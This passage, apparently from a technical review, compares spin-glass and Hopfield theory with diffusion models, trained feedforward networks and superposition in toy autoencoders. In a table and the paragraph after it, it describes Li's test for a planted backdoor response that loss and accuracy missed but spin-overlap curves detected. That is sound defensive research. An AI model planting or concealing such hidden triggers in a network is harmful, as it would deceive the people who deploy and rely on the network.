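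*Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) derives the collapse from the random energy model. The weights $w_\mu$ act as the probabilities of that model's states, and the distance to each example acts as the energy. As the noise falls, the sum that normalises the weights goes from having many comparable terms to being dominated by a few. Ota and Taki found the same condensation among the competitors in attention. The choice of a training example freezes, so collapse is a return to recall, unlike freezing into a spin glass.

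Biroli and colleagues solved the Gaussian case exactly and conjectured a general condition on the entropy of the noisy data. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) proves the conjecture. It also covers models in which each pixel's estimate depends on only part of the noisy image, or on a distorted version of it. The entropy condition no longer holds for these models, and collapse depends instead on how much information the restricted view carries. A small patch contains less information than the whole picture about which training image it came from, so such a model can avoid collapse at noise levels where a model that fits the training data exactly would already have collapsed.

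### Trained diffusion models

Trained networks need much less data to move from memorising to generating new images than the exact formula implies. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites results in which the number of training samples needed grows linearly with the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data actually vary. Once the training set is large relative to the network's capacity, the network cannot reproduce the exact average, and its smoother approximation produces new images.

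*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) followed this change in models trained on four image collections, including handwritten digits and photographs of churches. For each training-set size, Pham generated four times as many images as the model had seen and classified each by its nearest neighbours. An image counted as memorised if it was very close to a training example, and as spurious if it was far from all training examples but very close to another generated image, since the model had then produced nearly the same new image twice. The rest counted as generalised.

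With few training images, almost all generated images were memorised. As the training set grew, the memorised share fell and the generalised share rose, and spurious images appeared mainly around the crossover. For the church photographs, the spurious share peaked at 4,896 training images. Wider networks, which have more parameters, kept memorising at larger training set sizes. The energy landscape also flattened as the training set grew. Memorised and spurious images lay in steeper and larger basins, while generalised images lay in regions with many nearly flat directions. In a toy model with data on a circle, two training points gave two isolated minima, nine gave extra minima between the points, and a thousand gave a continuous low-energy ring.

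This resembles the path of the random-features Hopfield model, which loses its stored examples, passes through a glass phase and then recovers the features, but the middle stage looks different. Spurious images made up such a small share of the output that Pham plotted it on an enlarged scale, and memorised and generalised images coexisted around the crossover, so the models never reached a phase in which spurious states dominated. The measured share is probably too low, because a spurious image counts only if it appears at least twice, and generating eight times as many images as the training set contains revealed more of them. But even a larger share would show only that extra attractors exist. A spin glass would also need a broad distribution of overlaps between runs, which sorting images by nearest neighbours does not measure.

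Pham also examined Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model. For some prompts, four different noise inputs led to the same picture, and the energy was more sharply curved around these pictures than around an image that appeared to be newly composed. The curvature around the possibly spurious pictures was in between. Pham selected these examples by hand, so they show that a large model can have such attractors, but not how common they are.

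## Trained feedforward networks read as spin systems

Dense memories and exactly fitted diffusion models have an energy that their updates lower, but a feedforward network does not. It passes signals one way, from an input layer through hidden layers to an output layer. Each neuron applies an activation function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. The network does not settle into an attractor, so the phases of the Hopfield model do not apply to it directly.

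Researchers have still compared these networks with spin glasses in two ways, and "glass" means something different in each. In one, the neurons act as the spins and the weights stay fixed, as in Hopfield's network. In the other, the weights act as the spins and the data stay fixed, as in training.

| Situation | What moves | What stays fixed | What a glass would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall in a Hopfield network | Neurons | Weights | The network settles into states that match no stored pattern |
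| Training | Weights | Training data | Training runs get stuck in many different sets of weights |
| A trained network treated as a magnet | Neurons | Trained weights | The neurons have many unrelated low-energy states |

### The best possible weights

Elizabeth Gardner (1987) asked how many patterns a network could store if its weights were free to take the best possible values. A pattern is a fixed point if the field on every neuron has the same sign as the neuron's value in that pattern:

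$$\xi_i^\mu\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}\,\xi_j^\mu>0\quad\text{for every neuron } i \text{ and every pattern } \mu .$$

Mézard (1989) explains in *The space of interactions in neural networks* that these conditions separate if the couplings need not be symmetric. The weights into neuron $i$ then appear only in the $P$ conditions for that neuron, so we can treat each neuron alone. Each condition rules out half of all directions for the neuron's weight vector. Gardner used the replica method to calculate the fraction of directions that satisfy all $P$ conditions. For random patterns, some directions satisfy them all up to $P=2N$, a load of 2.

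A counting argument that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the same number. For $P$ inputs in general position, a neuron with $N$ weights can produce

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

of the $2^P$ possible lists of outputs. At $P=2N$ this is exactly half of them. A neuron with 1,000 weights can produce 99% of the possible lists for 1,900 inputs, but only 1.5% for 2,100, and the change becomes sharper as $N$ grows.

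The Hebb rule's limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron is about 14 times lower than Gardner's limit of 2, even though the Hebb limit allows 1.6% of neurons to be wrong and Gardner's requires every bit to be right. With 1,000 neurons and no errors allowed, the Hebb rule stores about 72 patterns and the best weights store about 2,000.

Patterns stored at the very limit have almost no protection against a damaged cue. To get basins of attraction, we can require each field to exceed a margin $\kappa$, measured in units of the typical field that a random pattern produces. The maximum load is then

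$$\alpha=\left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(z+\kappa)^2\,dz\right]^{-1},$$

which is 2 for $\kappa=0$ and 0.52 for $\kappa=1$. Gardner also found that the limit rises when the patterns are correlated, while correlated patterns lower the capacity of the Hebb rule. Weights that training has fitted to structured data may therefore hold far more than the Hopfield limit suggests.

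The best weights need not be symmetric, so the network may not settle if it starts away from a pattern. *The phase space of interactions in neural networks with definite symmetry* gives the maximum load for sparsely connected networks as a function of how symmetric the weights must be.

### Glassy weights and slow training

In Gardner's setting the patterns are the quenched disorder, and the energy of a weight vector is the number of patterns it gets wrong. Below a load of 2 there is no glass. If two weight vectors satisfy all the conditions, so does any weighted average of them. The solutions therefore form one connected region, which simple learning algorithms can reach. At a load of 1, a Hopfield network with Hebbian weights is a spin glass in its neurons, but the space of weights that store the same patterns perfectly is not glassy.

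Above a load of 2, no weight vector satisfies every condition, so a neuron can at best make few errors. Györgyi and Reimann conclude in *Beyond storage capacity in a single model neuron* that the weights then form a glass of the same type as the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, with full replica symmetry breaking.

Restricting the weights to $\pm1$ causes difficulties at lower loads, because the average of two different $\pm1$ vectors is not a $\pm1$ vector. The maximum load is then about 0.83. According to *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks (2023)*, algorithms have difficulty finding $\pm1$ weights when a large, long-range cluster of solutions disappears.

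The review *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks (2025)* describes an idealised case in which a deep network's loss, the training error to be minimised, has exactly the form of a spin-glass energy. The weights are the spins, and the sum of their squares is fixed. If real training behaved this way, it would get stuck at a high loss.

Measurements show that feedforward networks usually do not behave like typical glasses during training. *Comparing Dynamics (2018)* followed four kinds of network, one of them with 18 hidden layers and about 20 million weights. As the loss fell, the weights showed ageing, the same dependence on history that an overloaded Hopfield network shows in its neurons. The longer training had run, the more slowly the weights moved away from their current values. But the loss reached nearly zero, while the comparable glass model stays trapped well above its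 minimum. *Comparing Dynamics* attributes the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions, along which the loss hardly changes, rather than to barriers. Only a network with too few weights for its data behaved like a typical glass.

Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, located the boundary between these regimes by training about 10,000 small networks, most of them to tell even from odd handwritten digits. The loss fell to practically zero above about 0.18 weights per training image, or roughly 10,800 weights for 60,000 images. This is 5.6 images per weight, compared with 2 for a single neuron trained on random labels. Real digit labels are far from random, which probably explains much of the difference.

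They then added random noise to the weight updates, which acts as temperature. The weights showed ageing at low temperature. Unlike the particles of a glass, however, they did not get caged around one position, and their relaxation times stayed finite at every temperature above zero.

Ageing alone is thus weak evidence of a glass, and it also depends on the training algorithm. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization (2026)* tracks the direction in weight space along which the loss has the highest curvature. This direction gradually stabilised under stochastic gradient descent but kept shifting throughout training under Adam, another common algorithm.

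Slow relaxation without trapping may also explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and starts to generalise only much later. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape (2026)* discusses a proposal that this delay is the relaxation of a glass. In the supporting calculations, weights that generalise fill a much larger volume than weights that memorise, yet training stays among the memorising weights for a long time.

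In *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine*, Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025) let both the neurons and the weights vary in a simulated ten-layer network, with up to 2,000 images of handwritten digits held fixed at the input and their labels at the output. Copies of the network stayed similar in the layers near the input and output, which they call solid, but lost almost all resemblance in the middle layers, which they call liquid. Within a solid layer, the weights of different copies formed clusters inside clusters, as Parisi's solution would suggest.

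Test accuracy peaked at about 98%, with roughly 25 training images per neuron of layer width. The detailed measurements come from networks with 100 or 200 images per neuron, whose layers had only 20 or 10 neurons and whose accuracy had already begun to fall. These measurements show that a network can be glassy in some layers and not in others, but in a regime that practitioners would avoid.

### From a spin glass to a hidden order

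Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024), in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, let the neurons move and kept the weights fixed. They replaced each neuron of a feedforward network with a spin and used the weight between two neurons as their coupling, acting in both directions:

$$E=-\sum_{k=1}^{L}\sum_{i,j}J^{(k)}_{ij}\,s^{(k-1)}_i s^{(k)}_j .$$

Here $J^{(k)}$ is the weight matrix between layers $k-1$ and $k$, and $L$ is the number of such matrices. Each epoch of training (one pass through the data) gives new weights and therefore a new spin system, whose phases can be compared with those from the previous epoch.

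Before training, the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance $C/n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons per layer. The magnet is then a layered version of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. Using the replica method, Barney and colleagues showed that it becomes a spin glass below

$$T_c=\sqrt{2C\cos\frac{\pi}{L+2}} .$$

A spin in an inner layer has couplings to two layers, with a total variance of $2C$. The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model freezes at a temperature equal to the square root of the total variance, which would be $\sqrt{2C}$ here. The cosine in the formula corrects for the first and last layers, which have a neighbour on only one side. For $C=1$ and $L=4$, the formula gives a freezing temperature of 1.32, compared with 1.41 for a very deep network.

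Training makes the weights depend on one another, so averaging over random weights no longer works. For a single network, Barney and colleagues used the equations of David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer, known as the TAP equations. They determine the magnetisation $m_i$ of every spin, and near the transition, where all the $m_i$ are small, they become linear:

$$m_i=\frac1T\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j-\frac1{T^2}\sum_jJ_{ij}^2\,m_i .$$

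The first term is the field from the other spins. The second removes the part of that field that spin $i$ caused by influencing its neighbours. Setting every $m_i$ to zero always solves the equations, and this solution is the paramagnet. As the temperature falls, the transition occurs when another solution first appears. If very many appear together, the low-temperature phase is a glass, and if only one appears, along with its negative, the phase is ordered.

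The ordinary Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model shows how a trained direction changes the transition. If the couplings have variance $1/N$, the sum of $J_{ij}^2$ for each spin is 1, and a solution along an eigenvector of the coupling matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda$ requires $T^2-\lambda T+1=0$. The largest eigenvalue of the random matrix is 2, with many others just below it, so the transition is at $T=1$ and leads to a glass.

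Adding a single pattern by the Hebb rule, with strength $s>1$, pushes one eigenvalue out of the bulk to $s+1/s$, and the equation gives $T=s$. For $s=2$ the eigenvalue is 2.5, and the spins begin to align with the pattern at $T=2$, well above the temperature at which the random couplings would freeze them. This is the transition of the one-pattern ferromagnet, except that the pattern is hidden and nobody deliberately stored it.

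Barney and colleagues found the same kind of change in trained networks. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. One type used a step activation, so its neurons took values of $\pm1$ like spins, and the other used ReLU activations. They trained each type at two learning rates, which set the size of the weight updates.

| Activation | Learning rate | Epochs | Digits misclassified |
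|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.0001 | 500 | 2.7% |
| Step | 0.000001 | 960 | 7.4% |
| ReLU | 0.0001 | 60 | 1.9% |
| ReLU | 0.000001 | 960 | 2.7% |

At the higher learning rate, the glass disappeared within the first few epochs. A few eigenvalues separated from the rest, which kept their original distribution, so a single solution appeared at the transition instead of many. Barney and colleagues call the new phase a hidden order. Its transition temperature grew as a power of training time, and the exponent decreased at about the time the error rate stopped improving.

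The lower learning rate made the early stage slow enough to observe. The transition temperature stayed nearly constant for several epochs, then began to grow, and the gap between the leading eigenvalue and the others jumped at about the same time. Barney and colleagues interpret this as the move from lazy learning, in which the weights barely change and the network behaves like a linear approximation of its starting point, to rich learning, in which the weights develop structure from the data. If so, the hidden order begins when the network starts to learn features.

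Restricted Boltzmann machines go through a similar change early in training, but they usually start as paramagnets, whereas a feedforward network with $C=1$ starts in the glass phase at $T=1$. A load limit like 0.138 plays no part in either case.

The linear equations hold only near the transition temperature. More solutions could appear at lower temperatures, so the experiments do not show whether training removes the spin-glass phase or leaves one at temperatures below the ordered phase.

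### Overlaps between simulated copies

Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, built the same kind of magnet from a network's weights and simulated it at many temperatures. In the standard experiment, the network distinguished the digits 0 and 1, and the magnet consisted of its three hidden layers of 256 neurons each. At each temperature, Li ran 1,000 copies for 200 sweeps and averaged the absolute overlap over all pairs of copies. The curve of this average against temperature describes an individual network without using its data. For 768 unfrozen spins, chance would give an average of about 0.03.

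Trained and untrained networks had clearly different curves below a temperature of about 2.5, with larger overlaps in the trained ones. Repeating the simulation on one network hardly changed its curve, and ten networks trained on the same task differed much less from one another than from untrained ones. Li found a similar distinction for networks trained on colour photographs and on text by Shakespeare.

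| Property | What Li varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Length of training | The overlap was still rising after loss and accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy was above 99.9% at both step 792 and step 3,168, but the curves differed |
| Capacity | Arrangement of 768 neurons, from 3 layers of 256 to 16 layers of 48 | Deeper networks of moderate width had the largest overlaps, and the best shape depended on the task |
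| Generalisation | Training on 5–20% of the data, or with some labels flipped | With less data, the curves were closer to those of untrained networks. With flipped labels, large overlaps persisted to higher temperatures while test accuracy fell |
| Robustness | A hidden response to one random input, planted before normal training | Training at a low learning rate left the network vulnerable to the planted input, and its curve differed from that of a safely trained network with similar accuracy |

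Li interprets larger overlaps as a sign of more metastable states. The average does not establish this, because the overlaps are also large if all copies settle into one state or its inverse. The results of Barney and colleagues make the second explanation more likely for a well-trained network. Plotting the full distribution of overlaps would distinguish the two explanations, as it does in the Hopfield model.

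A few strong directions would also explain why Li saw little change in histograms of the weights. In a $256\times256$ matrix of random weights with variance $1/256$, a pattern of strength 2 changes each entry by only about 0.008, while a typical entry has size 0.06. The pattern raises the variance of the weights by less than 2% but can double the transition temperature.

The capacity result is the least stable of the four. Li also varied the number of digits the network had to distinguish, from 2 to 10. When the network received 32 numbers per image instead of 10, most tasks with three or more digits gave smaller overlaps, closer to those of an untrained network. In the noise experiment, overlaps also rose when the network memorised wrong labels, so a large overlap indicates that the weights have acquired structure, but not necessarily useful features.

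The robustness test is the most practical one because loss and accuracy did not reveal the planted response. The test worked when Li injected the planted vector directly into the layers under study, but a visible mark planted in the input photographs produced no comparable signal in the curves.

### Does the magnet describe the network?

**Two-way couplings.** Signals in a feedforward network only go forward, whereas in the magnet later layers also act on earlier ones. This difference matters little at high temperature. If we fix the input spins, the average of a spin is of order $1/T$ in the first hidden layer and $1/T^2$ in the second, and the second layer affects the first only at order $1/T^3$. The average spins are then close to the activations in a forward pass through a tanh network. *Correspondence Between Ising Machines and Neural Networks (2025)* uses a relation of this kind to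 obtain couplings for a spin system from a trained tanh network. But the hidden order and Li's large overlaps appear at low temperature, where the feedback is strong.

When a network classifies an image, the image fixes the input layer, which applies a field to the next layer. In Barney and colleagues' spin system, the input spins are free, so its ordered phase is a state the neurons would settle into with no image present. That state and its inverse cannot by themselves distinguish ten digits.

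Unlike a spin, a ReLU neuron can take any positive value, so we can double all its incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing what the network computes. But doing this to every hidden neuron raises the transition temperature of the corresponding spin system from 1.19 to 2.00, for a random network with one hidden layer, equal layer widths and $C=1$. The transition temperature alone is therefore a poor measure of what a network has learned.

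The gap between the leading eigenvalue and the rest is better evidence, since rescaling all hidden neurons equally cannot create it in a random network. Barney and colleagues also found that the quantity in the second term of their equations changed by at most 1.2% during training, which rules out a general growth of the weights as the cause. Their step-activation networks, whose neurons do take the values $\pm1$, gave similar results, but Li's experiments include no such check.

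**No identified features.** Barney and colleagues speculate that the hidden order encodes the classification task. To test this, one could remove the leading eigenvector from the weights and see which digits the network then confuses, or compare the eigenvector with the strokes and shapes to which the hidden neurons respond. Neither they nor Li did either. In a Hopfield network, a researcher can compute the overlap with each stored pattern because the patterns are known, but here there is no known pattern to compare with the ordered state.

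### Repeats and larger models

The published experiments on neurons as spins are small by current standards. The networks had at most three hidden layers of 512 neurons in one study and 768 hidden neurons in the other, and Li notes that simulating the spins of a large model would take too much computation. The TAP equations scale better, because computing the transition temperature requires only the leading eigenvalues of a sparse matrix. At a 2025 American Physical Society meeting, Galitski, Barney and Winer presented the result again and announced a quantum version of the network, rather than a test on larger models, as the next step.

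*Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model (2025)* treats transformers as spin systems, but uses a different mapping, with vector spins. It reports one transition as the temperature used for generating text varies and another as the number of parameters varies. Neither is a transition from a glass to an ordered phase during training.

Opus and Lu (2026) came closest to following overlaps through a learning transition in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*. They again treated the weights as the moving variables. They trained 64 networks on addition modulo 113, in four groups of 16 that differed only in their random starting points, and measured the overlaps between the weights of networks in the same group before and after grokking.

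Such a comparison requires matching the neurons of the two networks first. Exchanging two hidden neurons, along with their weights and biases (the constants added to their inputs), leaves a network's output unchanged, so two networks that compute the same function in the same way can have a weight overlap near zero. Opus and Lu therefore reordered the neurons in each pair of networks to match as well as possible. Their program moved the weights but not the biases, so the reordered network was no longer equivalent to the original.

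They discovered the error only afterwards and declared the outcome undetermined. In the one group with enough data, all 16 networks learned to generalise and the spread of the overlaps grew 5.6-fold, but the faulty matching could have caused that increase. Agreement between the networks' predictions, which did not depend on the matching, rose from 2% to 100%, as it must when all the networks learn to add correctly.

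## Pattern crosstalk and feature superposition compared

The spin systems built from trained feedforward networks have an ordered state, but nobody knows which features, if any, it contains. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the features first and then training a network to represent them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) does this with a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after compressing it. If the input has more features than the compressed layer has dimensions, the network can still represent them by giving them overlapping directions, called superposition. The overlaps cause crosstalk, as overlaps between stored patterns do in a Hopfield network.

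### An autoencoder with known features

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Most of them are zero, and a feature is active when its number is positive. The network computes

$$h=Wx,\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b).$$

Each column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of one feature. The first step multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's value and adds the results to get $h$, which has $m$ components. Here $m$ is the number of dimensions, not an overlap. The second step takes the dot product of $h$ with each $w_i$, adds a bias $b_i$ and sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the output $y$ as close as possible to $x$. If the network does not represent a feature, the length of that feature's $w_i$ shrinks to almost zero.

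Without the ReLU, the best the network can do is keep the $m$ most important features and drop the rest, as principal component analysis would. Elhage and colleagues found that the network with the ReLU did the same when features were often active, but began to represent more than $m$ features as they made the features rarer.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, and its value when active is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network can represent one feature exactly and always output the mean of the other, which gives a mean squared error of $p/3-p^2/4$. It can also give the two features opposite directions, $+1$ and $-1$. If only one is active, the output is exact because the ReLU sets the other feature's negative reading to zero. If both are active, the network outputs zero for the smaller value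 and reduces the larger by that value, which gives a mean squared error of $p^2/3$ overall. Opposite directions are therefore better when $p$ is below $4/7$.

The best weights jump from one arrangement to the other where the two error curves cross, which Elhage and colleagues call a first-order phase change. They use "phase change" loosely for any discontinuous change, without requiring the limit of an infinite system. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without biases exactly and found that the best weights sometimes move smoothly between arrangements and sometimes jump.

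With 400 features in 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Different shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interfered only with others in the same shape. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is partly peculiar to the toy model.

### Matching the autoencoder to a Hopfield network

Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading for feature $i$ is

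$$w_i\cdot h=|w_i|^2x_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j .$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the crosstalk. The field on a neuron in a Hopfield network splits in the same way, which suggests that the parts of the two models correspond.

Elhage and colleagues compare the autoencoder with compressed sensing, which recovers a long list of mostly zero numbers from a few measurements, and with the Thomson problem of spacing charges on a sphere. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, use the language of statistical physics but do not mention the Hopfield model. Most of the matches below therefore come only from comparing the equations.

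| Hopfield network | Autoencoder | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ two-valued neurons | $m$ real-valued dimensions | Equations |
| $P$ stored patterns | $n$ feature directions | Equations |
| Load, $P/N$ | Features per dimension, $n/m$ | Equations |
| Overlap of the state with a pattern | Reading $w_i\cdot h$ of a feature | Equations |
| Crosstalk from other patterns | Crosstalk from other features | Guo and colleagues use the same term |
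| Overlap with a pattern as order parameter | Fraction of features that the network represents | Guo and colleagues call the fraction an order parameter |
| Energy of a state | Training loss of a set of weights | Guo and colleagues compare the loss to an energy |

The match between the Hopfield energy and the loss is loose, because the energy depends on the neurons while the loss depends on the weights. *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026) draws a different parallel for autoencoders in general, treating the compressed coordinates as spins on a sphere and the weights as quenched disorder, and comparing training to noisy motion in an energy landscape.

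The autoencoder also makes only one pass, so it has no attractors and its errors cannot feed back into the crosstalk. The one-step calculation, which covers only the beginning of recall in a Hopfield network, is therefore complete for the autoencoder.

### Crosstalk from active features only

In a Hopfield network that recalls one pattern, all the other stored patterns add crosstalk, with a total variance of $P/N$.

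In the autoencoder, an inactive feature adds nothing to $h$, so it cannot disturb the reading of any other feature. Guo and colleagues give the variance of the crosstalk, when the network represents all $n$ features and $E$ of them are active, as

$$\sigma^2=E\cdot\overline{v^2}\cdot\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)} .$$

$\overline{v^2}$ is the mean square of an active feature's value. It equals $4/3$ here because the values are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The last factor is the smallest possible average squared overlap between $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions. For $n\gg m$ it is close to $1/m$, the average squared overlap between random directions.

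With $n=10{,}000$ features, $m=1{,}000$ dimensions and 50 active features, the average squared overlap is 0.0009, so the variance is $50\times\frac43\times0.0009=0.06$. The typical disturbance is 0.24, compared with an average signal of 1. A Hopfield network with ten random patterns per neuron has a crosstalk variance of 10 and cannot recall them. The autoencoder's variance would be similar only if nearly all its features were active at once.

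| Active features out of 10,000 | Crosstalk variance in 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 12 |

The other 9,950 features should read zero, but they also receive this disturbance. A negative bias removes most of these false readings. In Guo and colleagues' equations, the best bias for this example is, to leading order, about 2.4 standard deviations of the crosstalk, so about 1% of the inactive features produce a small false output. The hidden-unit threshold in a compositional Boltzmann machine works in the same way.

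Training reduces the variance only slightly, because random directions would already give 0.067. Training also changes the shape of the crosstalk distribution. When Guo and colleagues trained the directions but kept their lengths equal, large positive disturbances became rarer than in a bell curve with the same variance. Only positive disturbances pass through the ReLU, so having fewer large ones lowers the loss.

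### Hopfield networks with sparse patterns

The comparison so far puts the Hopfield model at a disadvantage because its patterns have half their neurons at $+1$. *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* notes that the classical model is no longer the natural choice when neurons are rarely active, and lists earlier alternatives by David Willshaw, Shun-ichi Amari and others.

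Mikhail Tsodyks and Mikhail Feigelman showed in 1988 that a modified Hebb rule can then store far more patterns. Let each neuron be 0 or 1, with a small fraction $a$ of neurons active in each pattern. The modified rule subtracts this average before multiplying:

$$J_{ij}=\frac{1}{Na(1-a)}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}(\xi_i^\mu-a)(\xi_j^\mu-a).$$

If the network is in one stored pattern, the fields on its active and silent neurons differ by exactly 1 on average. The variance of the crosstalk is $\alpha a$ instead of $\alpha$, since only active neurons send signals. Each neuron becomes active if its field exceeds a threshold just below the average field of the active neurons. A silent neuron then becomes active by mistake with a probability of about $e^{-1/(2\alpha a)}$. These mistakes must be fewer than the correctly active neurons, so the probability has to be smaller than $a$, which gives

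$$\alpha<\frac{1}{2a|\ln a|}.$$

| Fraction of active neurons | Limit in patterns per neuron |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.005 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 72 |

The formula is exact only as $a$ goes to zero. At realistic values of $a$, the threshold must also be low enough for the active neurons to exceed it. For example, at $a=0.01$ we might allow 2% of the active neurons to drop out and one false activation for every ten correct ones. The first update then stays within these limits only up to about four patterns per neuron.

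Sparse patterns thus remove much of the gap between the two models. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with 50 of 10,000 features active, a fraction of 0.005, the autoencoder represented all the features in 350 dimensions, or 29 per dimension. The sparse Hopfield limit at the same fraction is 19 patterns per neuron. Each sparse pattern also contains less information, about 81 bits instead of 1,000 when 1% of 1,000 neurons are active, so the total information stored rises much less than the number of patterns.

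In the sparse Hopfield network, few neurons are active in each pattern, and the network recalls one pattern at a time. The autoencoder has few active features in each input and reads out all 50 together. Their limits look alike because both tasks require picking out a few active units from many silent ones amid random noise. The sparse Hopfield limit is equivalent to $aN\ln(1/a)<N^2/(2P)$, where the left side is the number of active neurons times the logarithm of the ratio of total to active neurons. The critical width of the autoencoder has the same form.

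*On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* also combines sparse patterns with interactions among more than two neurons. These interactions increase capacity for sparse patterns, as they do for ordinary ones.

### From partial to full representation

Guo and colleagues trained the autoencoder with up to 65,536 equally important features and varied its width $m$. In narrow networks the features split into a group with directions of substantial length and a group with lengths near zero, although all the features were statistically identical. Wider networks represented more features, and above a critical width they represented all of them. Even below this width the networks represented more than $m$ features, so superposition occurs on both sides of the transition.

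The transition comes from two competing costs. Dropping a feature costs its whole contribution to the input, whatever the width. Keeping it exposes it to crosstalk and adds crosstalk to all the others, so the total cost of crosstalk grows as the square of the number kept. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of features that the network represents, and $L_0=\frac43E/n$ the loss if it drops them all, where $E$ is now the mean number of active features. For sparse features with values spread evenly between 0 and 2, Guo and colleagues' asymptotic loss can be written as

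$$\frac{L}{L_0}=1-\rho+\frac{m^*}{2m}\,\rho^2,\qquad m^*=E\ln\frac nE .$$

The loss is lowest at $\rho=m/m^*$ when the network is narrower than $m^*$, and at $\rho=1$ when it is wider. The fraction $\rho$ reaches 1 without a jump, so the transition is continuous. Other distributions of values change the factor in front of $E\ln(n/E)$.

| | Narrower than the critical width | Wider than the critical width |
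|---|---|---|
| Features represented | Some | All |
| Main source of loss | Dropped features | Crosstalk |
| Loss far from the transition | $\frac43\,E/n$ | $\frac23\,\frac{E^2}{nm}\ln\frac nE$ |
| Effect of doubling the active features | Loss doubles | Loss nearly quadruples |
| Effect of doubling the width | Small | Loss halves |

For 10,000 features with 50 active, the formula gives a critical width of 265, while the trained networks represented all features from a width of about 350. With 1,000 dimensions, the loss should be about 13% of $L_0$. The formula also predicts a constant number of represented features per dimension below the transition, but in the experiments this number rose with width and peaked near the critical width. Solving Guo and colleagues' approximation numerically, without assuming extreme sparsity, matches the experiments much more closely.

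At a width of 350, the number of active features per dimension is 0.143, close to Hopfield's 0.138. The match is a coincidence, because the formula gives a ratio of $1/\ln(n/E)$ at the transition, which falls from 0.19 for 50 active features among 10,000 to 0.10 for 50 among a million.

Compressed sensing has a similar threshold, since recovering a list with $k$ non-zero entries out of $n$ takes a number of measurements proportional to $k\ln(n/k)$. Elhage and colleagues use this as an upper bound on how much superposition the autoencoder can achieve. Guo and colleagues find that training stops using superposition for all the features at about the same width.

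### Why one transition is abrupt and the other gradual

In a Hopfield network, all patterns have the same strength in the couplings, so retrieval fails for all of them together. An autoencoder that is slightly too narrow instead drops a few features and still represents the others well.

Guo and colleagues removed this freedom by forcing all directions to have the same length, just as the Hebb rule gives all patterns equal weight. The transition disappeared, although the loss curve kept a similar bend. The transition therefore depends on training being able to give up some features to protect the rest, which a Hebbian network cannot do.

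The transition is even more gradual when some features are active more often than others. When Guo and colleagues made the probability that feature $i$ is active proportional to $i^{-\epsilon}$, the network represented the common features first, gave them more room and reached full representation only at a larger width. The transition remained recognisable for $\epsilon$ up to about 1. At $\epsilon=2$, feature lengths varied continuously, so the features could no longer be sensibly divided into represented and dropped.

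*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used the penalty on large weights to make the autoencoder represent few or many features. When it represented many, the loss fell as a power of the width for several distributions of feature frequency, but when it represented few, this happened only if the frequencies followed a power law. Part of the theory may carry over to language models. Guo and colleagues report that the same work found the loss falling in inverse proportion to width in open language models, as the theory predicts when all features are represented.

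Neither Elhage and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues demonstrates a spin-glass phase. Guo and colleagues repeated some settings from ten random starting points, and the loss and the number of represented features hardly changed between runs. This is weak evidence against a glass, since different glassy states can have almost the same energy. A stronger test would compare the table of overlaps between feature directions, $W^TW$, across runs. Rotating the hidden layer does not change $W^TW$, and each feature keeps its label, so the neuron-matching problem that spoiled Opus and Lu's experiment would not arise.

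However, this test could mislead if all the features are identical, because exchanging two of them gives an equally good solution. Two runs could then have very different tables without a spin-glass phase. Giving the features clearly different frequencies would remove most of these exchanges.

### Data points and features

The experiments above use a fresh random input at every step. In a 2023 note, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, researchers at Anthropic trained the same autoencoder on limited training sets. The network stored individual data points in superposition when it had few examples, and stored the features when it had many. At intermediate sizes it showed double descent, in which the error on new data gets worse before it improves again. Marius Hobbhahn replicated most of the findings.

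Low crosstalk favours memorisation. Anthropic gives the example of a language model that memorises passages of text. Two passages never occur at the same moment, so in the autoencoder's terms only one item is active at a time, and the passages can have overlapping directions without disturbing each other.

The order of the stages resembles the learning transition in the random-features Hopfield model, but in that model the middle stage is a spin glass. Double descent is only a rise in error on new data, which can have many causes, so it does not establish that the networks' middle stage is a glass. Testing for one would require training several networks on the same limited set and checking whether they store unrelated mixtures of data points and features. Anthropic describes the investigation as very preliminary. Because the networks learn by gradient steps, the number of examples per feature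 in the Hopfield model does not predict where their transition lies.

### An Ising model of learned features

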